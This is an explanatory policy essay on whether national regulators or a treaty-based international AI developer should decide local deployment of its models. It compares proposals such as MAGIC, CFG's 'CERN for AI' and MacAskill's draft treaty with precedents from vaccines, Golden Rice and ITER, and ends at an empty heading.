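# National regulators and AI models released by an international developer: who decides on local deployment

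## The proposed international developer and the points where national law could reach its models

In AI policy debates, an international developer is an organisation that states would create by treaty to build advanced AI models on their joint behalf. Several groups of researchers have proposed one since 2023. In the most ambitious proposals, the treaty would also give the organisation the exclusive right to train models above a set size, and every member state would ban anyone else from doing so on its territory. No such organisation exists. If states created one, then once it had models ready for use, the organisation, national regulators, or both would have to decide whether, for example, a hospital in Portugal or a bank in Kenya could use them.

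Almost nobody has written about who decides whether an international developer's models can be deployed in a given country. People who propose such a developer mostly focus on who builds the models, because they see the danger there, and leave release for later. They mention release in footnotes and brief asides, which don't all agree.

### A single developer for the world

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argued for a full monopoly. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that can do most human work at least as well as people can. The consortium would be exclusive, the only place in the world where anyone may develop advanced AI. It would be safety-focused, starting with models no more capable than existing ones and moving to stronger ones only after proving the earlier ones safe. It would be secure, with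 systems cut off from the internet, strict background checks on staff, and a site in a neutral country (they mention Singapore). It would also be collective, set up by a treaty that all nations could join, with every signatory sharing in the benefits.

To keep the developer's work exclusive, member states would order cloud-computing companies, which almost all AI companies work with, to refuse any training run above a threshold. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on a computer. Members would lower the threshold over time, as better algorithms get more out of the same computing power, and would back it with export controls on AI chips. Below the threshold, companies would carry on much as before, and narrow systems for medical imaging or fraud detection would not change. In a footnote, Hausenloy and colleagues raise the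 possibility of a second, lower threshold. Training runs between the two would stay legal, but the country where they take place would supervise them through reporting and audits. Even the most centralised proposal therefore leaves national regulators a role, but it is limited to supervising how other developers train their models.

The three authors say very little about the release of the consortium's own models. They expect the first results to be scientific breakthroughs from narrow systems, and someone would have to verify that these pose no safety risk before they are released. They don't say who. General-purpose systems would come later, and the authors' only hint about their release is that members will need to share the profits fairly if the systems are "deployed by member states". That phrase could mean that governments run the systems themselves, or that each government decides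 whether to allow them into its own market. Since the sentence is about profits, it seems most likely that the authors didn't have anything so precise in mind.

The MAGIC proposal also explicitly leaves aside political feasibility and the specific legislation that a ban on large training runs would need. It does not mention legislation on the use of the finished models, even as an omission. That scope is reasonable for an eight-page paper about preventing a catastrophe, but accepting the whole proposal does not commit anyone to a particular view on local deployment. The philosopher William MacAskill, whose draft treaty accompanies Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, also wants a monopoly, in law or in fact.

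### Two designs without a monopoly

Other proposed developers would have competitors. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published *Building CERN for AI*, a plan for a joint laboratory named after CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Private companies would remain free to build rival models. The founding members would be EU and neighbouring states plus trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada, and the plan puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. CFG preferred to make the laboratory a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that pools public and private money for research. It rejected a treaty organisation as too slow to set up.

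CFG described release in much more detail than Hausenloy and colleagues did. The laboratory would at first publish its models openly, so that small firms could build on them. Once a model became too dangerous for that, the laboratory would license it to qualified firms in return for funding, and those firms would sell services based on it. The laboratory would run a model itself and sell access, through a new product team, only if the model raised extreme security concerns. The chapter on funding is blunter and says the laboratory would license its closed models to trusted companies "rather than serving its own models". Licensing would be the normal arrangement for advanced models, so citizens would usually get access through an ordinary company with an address and a bank account. CFG also proposed that the laboratory adopt the kind of safety framework expected under the code of practice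 for the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, so it evidently pictured a developer subject to European law.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different concern, dependence on foreign AI. By its figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. A mid-sized country can rent American or Chinese models and risk losing access, or it can hold back and fall behind. The paper proposes a partnership in which such countries pool computers, researchers and data to train their own models. Although the plan's main purpose is sovereignty, it does not clearly state who decides how the models are used within each country. One note leaves the founding members to choose between licensing, a central service, open release or a mixture, and assumes licensing for illustration.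 According to another note, "partnership members" may decide deployment strategies based on use cases, sovereignty and cost.

The memo does not make clear whether "members" there means all of them voting together or each deciding for itself, and who controls local deployment depends on which is meant. A state that joins to stop depending on decisions made elsewhere would be unlikely to want to give up its power to refuse a model. But Abecassis and colleagues describe sovereignty as something members reinforce "through collective governance", which sounds more like a joint vote. A proposal from the same year, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), includes both a US-led allied developer and domestic regulation of frontier AI among its four institutions, which at least suggests that national rules would continue to exist alongside a joint developer.

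Governments have taken limited steps towards such a developer. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the European Commission, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). According to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), it combines public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes it as non-profit, with €800 million in private commitments over five years, a small fraction of what CFG asked for. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start. EFAI is a public-private venture and has no monopoly. CERN, which is a treaty organisation, signed a statement of intent with the French company Mistral in October 2026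 to build a model for particle physics, as Constantin (2026) reported in *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics*. Few consumer regulators will be concerned about a physics model, but the plan means that a treaty organisation with its own model is no longer purely hypothetical.

The exclusive version looks much further off. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published in November, says that no single actor, including any international organisation, can manage all the risks of frontier AI alone.

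### Training a model and deploying it

To train a model, computers process enormous amounts of data and adjust a very long list of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can then run the model. Running the finished model is called inference. Deployment means making the model available for use in a country, whether through an online service, a licensed company or published weights.

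Training and inference differ in their economics, as Abecassis and colleagues explain. Training is a single, concentrated expense that doesn't depend on how many users a country has. They project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. Inference costs grow with the number of users and arise wherever people use the model. This difference is their reason for pooling the training. It also has a legal consequence that they don't discuss. A treaty can police very large data centres because there are few of them and they are hard to hide, while use is spread across offices, clinics and phones around the world that are already subject to some country's ordinary law.

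The same body need not control both the development and the deployment of AI models. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, list developing frontier AI and distributing access to it as separate functions. One of the bodies they sketch, a "Frontier AI Collaborative", could acquire models from private companies and distribute them to poorer countries without training any itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would ban AI far beyond human ability, also separates the two. In its first article, parties promise neither to "develop" nor to "deploy" such AI. MAGIC's exclusive right, by contrast, is a limit on training runs, which on its face does not cover use.

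Access to a model can change greatly while the model stays the same. On 2 June 2026 the US company Anthropic gave European bodies, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Claude Mythos 5 model. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, and on 1 July it lifted the order. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026), in *Access is Not Safety*, use the case to argue for a multinational partnership that would guarantee its members access to its models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI on a US directive to Anthropic that June, describes a "quiet relocation" of the question of who may use such models, away from open politics. In both accounts, the developer's home government controls access. An international developer would also have a host state, and its founders would have to decide how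 much that state may interfere.

### Three routes from the developer to the user

How a model reaches people determines whom a regulator can write to, inspect or fine. None of the proposals examines this in detail, so the rest of this section is inference from how online services and regulators usually operate.

In the first case, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and answers requests over the internet. A user in Lisbon types a question, a server in another country computes the answer, and only text crosses the border. The supplier is the international organisation itself, which makes regulation difficult because such organisations usually have immunity from national courts and enforcement. The regulator can still reach the organisation's business customers, such as a bank that uses the service to assess loans or a firm that has built an app on it. It may also be able to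 give orders to the telecoms companies that carry the traffic. This arrangement does not suit MAGIC well, because Hausenloy and colleagues want the consortium's hardware isolated from the internet.

Licensees are a more familiar case for regulators, who have long experience of dealing with companies. The developer gives the weights, under contract, to a company that offers the model to customers. The company has staff, premises and assets in the countries where it does business, and regulators can demand documents, impose fines and order it to stop. CFG expects licensees to offer fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts a model to a particular task. The model that people end up using may then differ from the one the developer tested, so a regulator could trust the original test completely and still want to examine the model again. The developer can also specify in the licence which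 countries the company may serve, so a country that wants the model may find that no company has permission to sell it there.

Once a model's weights are published, anyone can download them, copy them and run the model on their own hardware, and neither the developer nor a government can recall the copies. Regulators can act against websites that host the weights and firms that build products with them, and they can supervise businesses that use the model. They can do little about a private person with a sufficiently powerful computer. Publication also makes the model available in every country at once, so if nine members accept open release and a tenth objects, people in the tenth can still obtain the model.

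EU law has its own names for some of these roles. A provider develops a model or system and places it on the market under its own name, and a deployer is a person or body using an AI system under its authority for anything other than private purposes. With the online service, the international developer appears to be the provider and the bank in the example the deployer. The roles are less clear under licensing, especially if the licensee adapts the model and sells it under its own brand.

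Under CFG's order of release, the laboratory would publish its safest models, license riskier ones, and run the most dangerous ones itself. For the models that worried it most, a national regulator would therefore have no licensee to deal with, only the laboratory itself. This is less of a problem for CFG's laboratory, which would be an EU body under EU law. If a treaty organisation with broad immunity followed the same order, its most dangerous models would be the hardest for national regulators to reach.

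### The regulators who might have a say

Most countries have no single office that decides whether people may use an AI model. Several authorities each hold a piece of the subject.

Consumer protection authorities deal with misleading claims, unfair contract terms and unsafe products, mostly after something has gone on sale. Data protection authorities check whether organisations handle personal information lawfully. For AI, that includes both training data and what users type in. A patient's history pasted into a chat window falls within their remit wherever the server is located.

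Sector regulators would also have power over many uses of an international developer's model, even in a country with no AI law. A medicines or medical devices agency may have to approve a diagnostic product before any hospital can buy it. A banking supervisor typically holds the bank responsible for how it uses software, rather than regulating the software itself. The newest regulators are AI authorities, such as the offices that enforce the EU AI Act, which supervise AI as such. Their remit is closest to what an international developer would do for itself, so they are the most likely to clash with it over who makes the final decision.

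The international developer and these authorities would mostly check for different things. MAGIC's check before release concerns safety, and the paper describing it is about existential risk. A model could pass that check and be no help to someone who wants to build a weapon, yet still quote borrowers terms that break local lending law or give poor medical advice in a language that nobody at the developer tested. Ho and colleagues make a related complaint about private companies, whose systems may not reflect the right values for every society or have the right language skills. An international organisation with members from many regions might do better, but it would still be testing centrally for conditions that differ from place to place.

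National and international controls can also support each other. Ho and colleagues suggest that states might restrict imports of AI from countries that an international body has not certified, much as they refuse flights from places not certified by the International Civil Aviation Organization. States would then enforce the international body's decisions through their own import controls.

Few authors have addressed local deployment directly, so this section draws the possible views partly from hints in these proposals and partly from existing law and the practice of other international bodies. On one view, national regulators keep all the authority they have today, and the international developer's models must satisfy local law like any other developer's. On another, the member states have already decided together through the international body, so its approval binds all of them. On a third,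 the international body assesses each model once, to a standard that members trust, and each country makes its own decision, relying on that assessment as much as it likes.

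## The view that national regulators keep full authority

On this view, an international developer that has tested a new model and judged it safe must still satisfy the authorities in every country where people would use it. A regulator could refuse the model, allow it only for some uses, attach conditions or withdraw permission later, just as it can with a private company's product. The regulator would have these powers even if its own government had helped to found the developer.

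No named author has defended this position for an international developer. The closest is a passing phrase in the multinational blueprint, where Abecassis and colleagues list possible features of their partnership "without preempting the sovereign choices of founding members". That reads more like a courtesy to governments that haven't joined yet than a rule about who approves a model for local use. An argument for the position would have to draw on general international law and the record of international bodies in other fields, such as vaccines, rice and fusion energy.

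### Territory, monopoly and accountability

A state governs what people sell and use on its territory. It can give up part of that power by treaty, as EU members have done in many fields, but the usual starting point is that it keeps the rest. The best-known authority for this is the 1927 *Lotus* case. After a French and a Turkish steamer collided on the high seas, Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch, and France objected that international law gave Turkey no permission to do so. The Permanent Court of International Justice sided with Turkey and held that one cannot presume restrictions on a state's independence. Modern courts apply this idea less strictly, and may find a restriction that a treaty doesn't spell out if the treaty's wording and purpose support it.

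MAGIC's members would promise to ban large training runs outside the consortium, and a member could keep the consortium's model out of its hospitals without breaking that promise. Governments could also promise to admit every model the consortium approves, but they would have to put that in writing and get it through their parliaments, where people would notice that their country was giving up the power to refuse a model.

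A monopoly on making something is also different from a licence to sell it. A drug company with a patent can stop rivals from making its drug for years, but it can't sell the drug until a medicines regulator approves it. A regulator that refuses approval doesn't infringe the patent. The same reasoning seems to apply to the developer's exclusive right, which is meant to prevent dangerous training by others. That danger doesn't grow when Portugal declines to use a finished model.

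Another argument for national authority is accountability for mistakes. If a model gives bad advice about insulin doses, the patient will complain to their own country's health ministry, courts and members of parliament. The staff of an international organisation answer to a council of governments, in which the patient's government is one of many members. Abecassis and colleagues point out that a firm can switch suppliers when dependence becomes a problem, while citizens cannot opt out of public services such as tax, health and education. They were writing about foreign AI companies, but someone whose benefits office relies on the international developer's model cannot opt out either. They also note that choices about training data and which behaviour to reward carry over into every application built on a model. An international developer would have to make those choices once for all its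 members, however fair-minded its staff were.

The territorial argument is strongest when a country wants to refuse a model, because the effects of a refusal fall mostly on its own people. It is much weaker when a country wants to release a model that the international developer has held back, because a model that helps someone build a weapon can hurt people anywhere. A defender of national authority can give up the power to release without losing much, since no single country could release the model by itself as long as the developer holds the weights.

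### A cholera vaccine from Seoul

The International Vaccine Institute (IVI) in Seoul is an international organisation that develops vaccines mainly for poorer countries. Its founding treaty opened for signature in 1996, and the institute came into being in 1997. Its best-known product is a cheap oral cholera vaccine. Vietnam already made such a vaccine, and in the 2000s IVI's scientists worked with its manufacturer to reformulate it to international standards. IVI then passed the technology to other manufacturers.

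Vietnam licensed the new version in 2009. India licensed it the same year, after a large trial in Kolkata, and the Indian company Shantha Biotechnics sold it as Shanchol. EuBiologics, a South Korean company, took over the technology in 2010, and South Korea's regulator licensed its version, Euvichol, in 2015. South Korea hosts the institute, but EuBiologics needed a licence there like any other manufacturer. In addition to their national licences, both Shanchol and Euvichol obtained prequalification from the World Health Organization, a quality check that UN agencies rely on when they buy vaccines.

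An international organisation created a product of obvious public value, and each national regulator still made its own decision. But no regulator had to deal with IVI itself. The applicants were ordinary companies with factories and local staff, because IVI develops vaccines and leaves the manufacturing to others. The vaccine is therefore a good precedent for a model that reaches users through a licensee, but much less useful for a developer that runs its own online service from abroad.

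### Golden Rice and an institute that courts could not reach

Golden Rice is a harder test because its permission was contested and then lost. Scientists engineered the rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind children and affects millions of them in countries where people live mostly on rice. The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI), at Los Baños in the Philippines, developed Golden Rice with national research institutes in the Philippines, Bangladesh and Indonesia, which bred the trait into varieties their farmers already liked.

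IRRI's *Golden Rice* reports that the Philippine Bureau of Plant Industry, part of the Department of Agriculture, issued permits for field trials of the rice on 20 May 2019, for its use in food and animal feed on 18 December 2019, and for commercial growing on 21 July 2021. Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had assessed the rice as safe between February and May 2018, but the Philippine authorities carried out their own reviews, which involved five government departments and a panel of independent experts. The Philippines became the first country to approve commercial growing, and farmers began planting in 2022.

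That October Masipag, a network of farmers and scientists, and Greenpeace asked the Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan, a Philippine remedy for threats to the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The court issued the writ in April 2023, according to MindaNews' *Supreme Court issues writ of kalikasan against Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* (2023). On 17 April 2024, the Court of Appeals revoked the commercial permit for Golden Rice, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" about its effects. It ordered an end to commercial growing and field testing until the safety, health and legal issues had been dealt with, according to the Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* (2024). It ruled the same way on an insect-resistant eggplant.

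The Court of Appeals narrowed its decision to those two crops in August 2024, but the Inquirer reported that the order to stop growing them stood. PhilRice, the government's rice research institute, asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling. The Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to a US Department of Agriculture report covered by the Manila Bulletin (2025). Other engineered crops have progressed in the meantime. ISAAA, a group that promotes crop biotechnology, reports in *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) that a rice with extra iron and zinc won approval for commercial growing in April 2026.

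In Bangladesh the question never reached a court. The Bangladesh Rice Research Institute (BRRI) applied to the agriculture ministry on 26 November 2017, and the application reached the environment ministry's biosafety committee on 4 December. Roberts (2024) complained in *Bangladesh still stuck in the past as locally grown Golden Rice* that it was still there more than six years later. The Philippine approval had no legal effect in Bangladesh, so BRRI's director-general could only wait for his government to act. He told the Dhaka Tribune that he believed it would follow the Philippines.

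IRRI barely appears in the legal record, although it did much of the science and applied jointly with PhilRice for the food and feed permit in 2017. The respondents in the Philippine Court of Appeals' *CA-G.R. SP No. 00038* (2024) are government departments, the plant bureau, PhilRice and the University of the Philippines Los Baños. The journalist Bautista reported that the permits the court revoked belonged to PhilRice and, for the eggplant, the university. The body that Philippine law could punish, and that had to stop planting, was an arm of the Philippine government.

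Suing IRRI would probably have failed anyway. In 1990 the institute dismissed a driver, Ernesto Callado, after he had an accident in one of its vehicles. It accused him of drunk driving, among other things. He complained of illegal dismissal, and a labour arbiter ordered IRRI to take him back and pay him about 83,000 pesos in lost wages. IRRI invoked its immunity, and a labour commission threw out the complaint. The Philippine Supreme Court upheld that decision in *Ernesto L. Callado vs. International Rice Research Institute* (1995).

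A presidential decree gave IRRI immunity from "any penal, civil and administrative proceedings" unless its director-general expressly waived it. Callado relied on a 1983 internal memorandum to staff, which stated that IRRI would be "happy" to waive immunity in dismissal cases. The court replied that the memorandum left the choice to IRRI, which had clearly refused in his case. Callado also argued that he would have no other remedy, but the judges answered that he could have taken his grievance to an internal council of employees and management.

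Together the cases tell a defender of national authority something useful. Philippine institutions approved Golden Rice, planted it and then banned it from commercial fields, and nobody had to serve a single order on IRRI. The immunity never came into it because a local body had applied for the permits and done the planting. Had IRRI planted the rice itself, without asking anyone, the regulator would have had to bring proceedings of exactly the kind the decree rules out. Refusing a permit is different. The institute would have had to ask for one, and an official who declines to grant a request isn't prosecuting anybody. (This last step is inference. *Callado* is a labour case, and the immunity in it came from a Philippine decree, so a court elsewhere might draw the line differently.)

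Regulators control vaccines and genetically engineered crops largely because these products are illegal until someone permits them. In most countries, a company can open a general-purpose chatbot to the public without prior approval, and the authorities step in only if something goes wrong. A developer with legal immunity could enter such a market without a regulator's approval. A country that wanted to keep the kind of control the Philippines had over Golden Rice would need either a licensing rule for AI models or a local company to hold responsible.

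### ITER and the French nuclear regulator

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France. Unlike in the vaccine and rice cases, a national regulator gives orders to the international organisation itself. China, the EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed the founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*, in 2006. Article 14 requires the organisation to obey French law on the health and safety of workers and the public, radiation and nuclear material, permits, the environment, and security against malicious acts.

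Several provisions protect this duty. ITER has the immunities it needs for its work, but under Article 12 they do not reduce its duty to comply with the laws that Article 14 covers. The director-general must take the steps needed to comply with those laws and must obtain the permits for building and running the reactor, with France's help where necessary. Staff may not take instructions from any government, but this rule does not affect the Article 14 duty either. Council decisions on Article 14 matters need the agreement of the European side, which hosts the project, so the other six members cannot outvote it on safety. Before the treaty entered into force, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) already required the provisional organisation to observe French law in the same fields.

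France uses these powers in full. A decree of 9 November 2012 authorised the organisation to create what French law calls basic nuclear installation no. 174. Like French nuclear operators, the organisation must publish a yearly safety report and ask a local information commission for its opinion. Inspectors visited the site five times in 2025, according to the ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026).

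From 2013, France's nuclear safety authority, ASN, required ITER to get its agreement before assembling the tokamak, the ring-shaped machine in which magnets will hold the hot fuel. Regulators call such a checkpoint a hold point. On 1 February 2021, ITER asked ASN to lift it. ASN refused almost a year later in a letter to ITER's director-general, *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (2022).

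The authority listed many problems. ITER's radiation maps did not show that it could keep workers' exposure under control. The design of the shielding was unfinished, and since shielding is heavy, the load on the building was still uncertain. The engineers' model of the structure left out recent design changes and defects that had already appeared on site. The first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber at the centre of the machine, had arrived with the wrong dimensions. The authority told ITER in the letter that assembly could not begin, and urged it to avoid any work on those sections that would be hard to undo.

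ITER's head of safety played down the dispute in *Tokamak assembly hold point* (Perrier, 2022), calling such checkpoints customary for any nuclear facility and writing that the schedule had not suffered so far. The hold barred ITER from welding the first two sections together in the reactor pit, a step it regarded as irreversible. ITER had hoped to give the regulator, ASN, its main answers by the middle of 2022, but ASN asked for a completely new file with a finished design. The hold was not the only cause of delay. ASN noted in its report for 2023 that work on the tokamak had stopped that year because of the misshapen sections and corrosion in cooling pipes. ITER had to lift one installed section back out for repair. According to ASN's successor, ASNR, assembly of the vessel still required authorisation at the end of 2025, and ITER planned to apply in 2026.

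French regulators have also made exceptions when ITER had a good argument. On 14 April 2026 they agreed to exempt the vacuum vessel from French and European rules on pressure equipment, because the strength it needs depends far more on magnetic forces than on the pressure of the cooling water. The ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026) welcomed the decision and accepted that the vessel would remain under the regulator's nuclear safety oversight. National rules written for ordinary products may fit an unusual international project badly, but here the regulator could adjust them without giving up control.

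ITER is the best evidence that a treaty organisation can operate under a national regulator with real power over it. It is also the precedent hardest to reconcile with the idea that regulators have such power automatically. If French nuclear law bound the organisation anyway, the seven members would have had little reason to write Article 14, which requires the organisation to respect that law, or to add that immunities do not weaken this requirement. The ITER Organization's *Rules and regulations* supports this reading. It starts from the principle that an intergovernmental organisation is subject to international law, and says the members stipulated respect for French law in the fields Article 14 covers because the work is nuclear. In other fields, the organisation relies on its own rules.

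The safer reading is that the members' consent gave France its power over the organisation itself. France needs no such consent to regulate the French contractors on the site, just as the Philippines needs none to regulate PhilRice. A defender of national authority could answer that the drafters were just being careful, since treaties often repeat what lawyers already believe, but the clause about immunities is hard to explain that way.

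Copying Article 14 into an AI treaty would not be enough either, because it covers only the laws of the host state. That is adequate for a reactor, which stays in Provence. An equivalent clause for an international developer based in Singapore would let Singapore's authorities inspect the data centre and perhaps stop a training run, but it would give a banking supervisor in Nairobi no authority over the model, even though the model might be in use there the day after its release. Members that wanted to keep authority over deployment would have to extend the clause to the law of every country where the organisation makes a model available.

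### The cost of waiting

Critics usually complain that national vetoes are slow, and Golden Rice is their standard example. In the Philippines, the 2017 application for food and feed use took about 33 months, and permission for commercial growing came more than a year and a half after that. The Court of Appeals revoked that permission less than three years later. NAST PHL (2024), the national science academy, objected that the ruling "unnecessarily delays" innovations that were already overdue. Roberts, who writes for a group that campaigns for crop biotechnology, blames "regulatory inertia" in Bangladesh while malnutrition continues. If the rice works as intended, children have gone blind while it awaited approval, and an international body with the power to approve it everywhere could have prevented that.

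The campaign group GRAIN, which opposes Golden Rice, thinks Bangladesh was right to take its time. It accuses IRRI of using approvals from four rich countries to put pressure on the biosafety committee, although those approvals were about importing the rice and Bangladesh had not yet assessed its effect on the environment. GRAIN is not neutral, but its objection to how the approvals were used has some merit. On its own website, IRRI describes the foreign agencies as having found Golden Rice "safe to plant and safe to eat". One of the agencies it names is Food Standards Australia New Zealand, which deals with food and has no particular reason to assess whether a crop will affect neighbouring fields in Bangladesh.

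Blame for the delay also extends beyond the regulators. Scientists put the beta-carotene genes into a Bangladeshi rice variety in 2002–03, according to the Dhaka Tribune, and BRRI applied for approval in 2017. Most of the wait therefore came before the biosafety committee received the application, though supporters would answer that strict rules also slowed development. In the Philippines, regulators approved the rice, but a court overruled them on constitutional grounds at the request of farmers and campaigners. Even if a treaty had taken the decision away from the plant bureau, the court might still have had the power to intervene.

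National decisions also limit the damage from a mistake. If the Philippine court was wrong, other countries could still grow the rice, and if the regulators were wrong to approve it, the harm would have been mostly local. A mistake in a single worldwide decision would have affected every country. This is probably the best reply to the complaint about delay, but a country loses more by refusing when one developer has an exclusive right. IRRI presents Golden Rice as an addition to vitamin supplements, fortified foods and a better diet, so a country that refuses it still has those. A country that refuses the only lawful developer's model may have to rely on something much weaker.

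AI models also become outdated faster than rice varieties. A variety approved after six years can still feed people, but developers now replace their leading models every few months, so a regulator that took six years to review one would in effect have refused it without having to give a reason. Reviews do not have to take that long. A technical specialist at the Philippines' national biosafety committee told an ISAAA workshop in 2026 that standard evaluations of engineered crops take 35 to 40 working days, and a model could still be current after a review of that length.

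## The view that the international body's decision should bind every member

On this view, the member states vote once on whether to release a model, and the result binds all of them. A national regulator could give evidence before the vote but could not refuse the model afterwards. Its government would have accepted this limit by signing the treaty.

No named author has argued at length that the international body's decision should bind every member. William MacAskill's draft treaty comes closest, but it does not mention national regulators. Most of the case for binding decisions therefore has to be inferred from what people want an international developer to achieve.

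### One decision instead of many

The organisation that trained a model knows more about it than anyone else. Its staff chose the training data, watched earlier versions fail and can run the weights as often as they like. A regulator in Lisbon would have to rely on the documents the developer sent and what it could learn by questioning the model. Giving every regulator a copy of the weights would narrow the gap but also create dozens of new places to steal them from. Some tests, such as those of whether a model can help someone design a pathogen, need expertise that few countries have and produce results that should not be shared widely.

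The argument for a binding decision is strong for dangers that are the same in every country, such as a model helping someone build weapons, because a second test adds little except a chance to catch the first laboratory's mistakes. It is weak for questions about local laws and languages, which the national regulator probably knows better than the developer.

Separate approvals also give members bargaining power. The developer would make one model for all members, so a member with a large market could threaten to refuse it unless the organisation lowered the price, changed the model's behaviour or built a data centre there. Economists call this hold-up. The other members would then pay for the concession or live with the changed model. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* describes a similar trade-off in voting rules. Unanimity protects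 each member from exploitation but makes decisions slow, while majority voting is faster but makes minorities more reluctant to join. A national refusal isn't formally a veto, because the other members can go ahead without that country, but it may have much the same effect if the country is a big enough customer.

Separate national reviews could also undermine the promise of shared benefits. Members with large, well-staffed regulators would finish their reviews first, and their hospitals and firms would get the model months before anyone else's. Poorer members might wait longest, even though all the members would have paid for the model. A single decision would at least open every market on the same day.

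Finally, the members would already have voted on the release. A government that votes for a release on the international board and then lets its own regulator block the model at home is acting inconsistently. This argument is weaker when the government voted against the release and lost. It agreed only to the procedure, and how much that agreement should count depends on how much say the procedure gave it.

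### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The draft treaty that Forethought published in January 2026 would create an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. It would have nine founding members: the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries and very large companies could join by buying shares. The US would hold a majority and could settle most questions alone. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), an international project can deliver most of its benefits even if other countries have real influence over only a few decisions.

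MacAskill's list of "major decisions" includes when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. Members also agree to "abide by the other agreements" of the organisation, and no clause lets a member opt out. Together, these provisions suggest that a member must accept a release once the vote has passed.

The wording could also be read more narrowly. A decision about when to deploy a model might only permit the organisation to offer it, leaving each country free to keep it out. "Agreements" could mean side treaties rather than board votes. However, enforcing the organisation's agreements is itself a major decision, so MacAskill evidently expected that some members might break them and that others might respond. He probably wasn't thinking about medicines agencies. He describes his proposal as "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". The treaty is also meant to be interim, with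 permanent arrangements due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first.

Even an explicit opt-out might not last under this draft. Amending the treaty is another major decision, so a large enough majority could take the opt-out away from a member that had joined because of it.

Countries that stay outside the organisation would keep more freedom than members to refuse its models, because they have not promised to let them in. A non-member counts as "in good standing" if it has not attacked members and has not trained models above 10^27 FLOP without permission. It can then buy access to the models the organisation chooses to offer, and it gets a share of the profits. It gives up influence over the organisation's decisions and the right to buy the most advanced chips.

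### Who could stop a release

MacAskill gives two different rules for major decisions. In the main text, a release needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. In the appendix, which contains the treaty, it needs only two-thirds of the votes.

Votes are proportional to equity. The US holds 52%, and the other founders hold 15% between them (15% each would total far more than 100%). Another 10% is reserved for countries in good standing, and later buyers can take the remaining 23%. Those buyers can include companies, whose shares carry no votes. MacAskill doesn't specify whether voteless shares count towards the total, or whether countries outside the organisation can vote with the 10%. If voteless shares don't count, the US share of the vote varies a lot.

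| Who votes | Points of equity that vote | US share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Founders, countries in good standing, and countries that have bought the whole 23% | 100 | 52.0% |
| Founders and countries that have bought the whole 23% | 90 | 57.8% |
| Founders and countries in good standing, after companies have bought the whole 23% | 77 | 67.5% |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% |

The US can block any release, because the other members cannot reach two-thirds without it. Any other founder can almost never block one alone. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally, each has about 1.9 of the 100 points. If every member votes and only one small founder objects, a release passes with about 98%. That founder could block it only if the countries outside the founding group also withheld their support. The nine founders together have 67 points, just over the 66.7 needed, so losing any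 one of them would then defeat the release.

When members cast only 77 or 67 points, the US alone holds more than two-thirds of them. Under the appendix's rule, it could then release a model against the wishes of every other member. The main text prevents this by also requiring six of the nine founders to agree. The US would therefore need the support of five other founders, and any four founders could block a release. The US would still be the only founder able to block one alone.

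MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards. If this is technically feasible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock the model. The data centres would also have kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use. If one leader could do so alone, an outvoted founder could stop a release, but only by shutting down the service for everybody. That may be a sensible precaution against the US seizing the project, but it wouldn't help a Dutch regulator that wants to keep one chatbot out of Dutch schools.

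Countries outside the founding group have much less power. If all votes are cast and the nine founders support a release that every other country opposes, it passes by 67% to 33%. If Kenya bought no shares, it would have only its part of the reserved 10%, half of which MacAskill divides equally between countries and half by population. With about 190 countries in good standing, that comes to roughly 0.06% of the equity. Kenya would also have no seat on the board, which requires more than 1% of the investment.

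Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) defends weighted voting because one vote per country would give people in about 100 small countries at least 100 times the voting power of Americans. That is a reasonable objection to equal votes, but it doesn't show that small countries should also give up their own regulators. The less say a country has in the joint decision, the harder it is to argue that its government has already consented. Forethought's overview of voting structures also lists lower compliance as a drawback of weighted voting, and a binding release decision would depend on compliance from the governments that had lost the vote.

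### How the EU approves medicines

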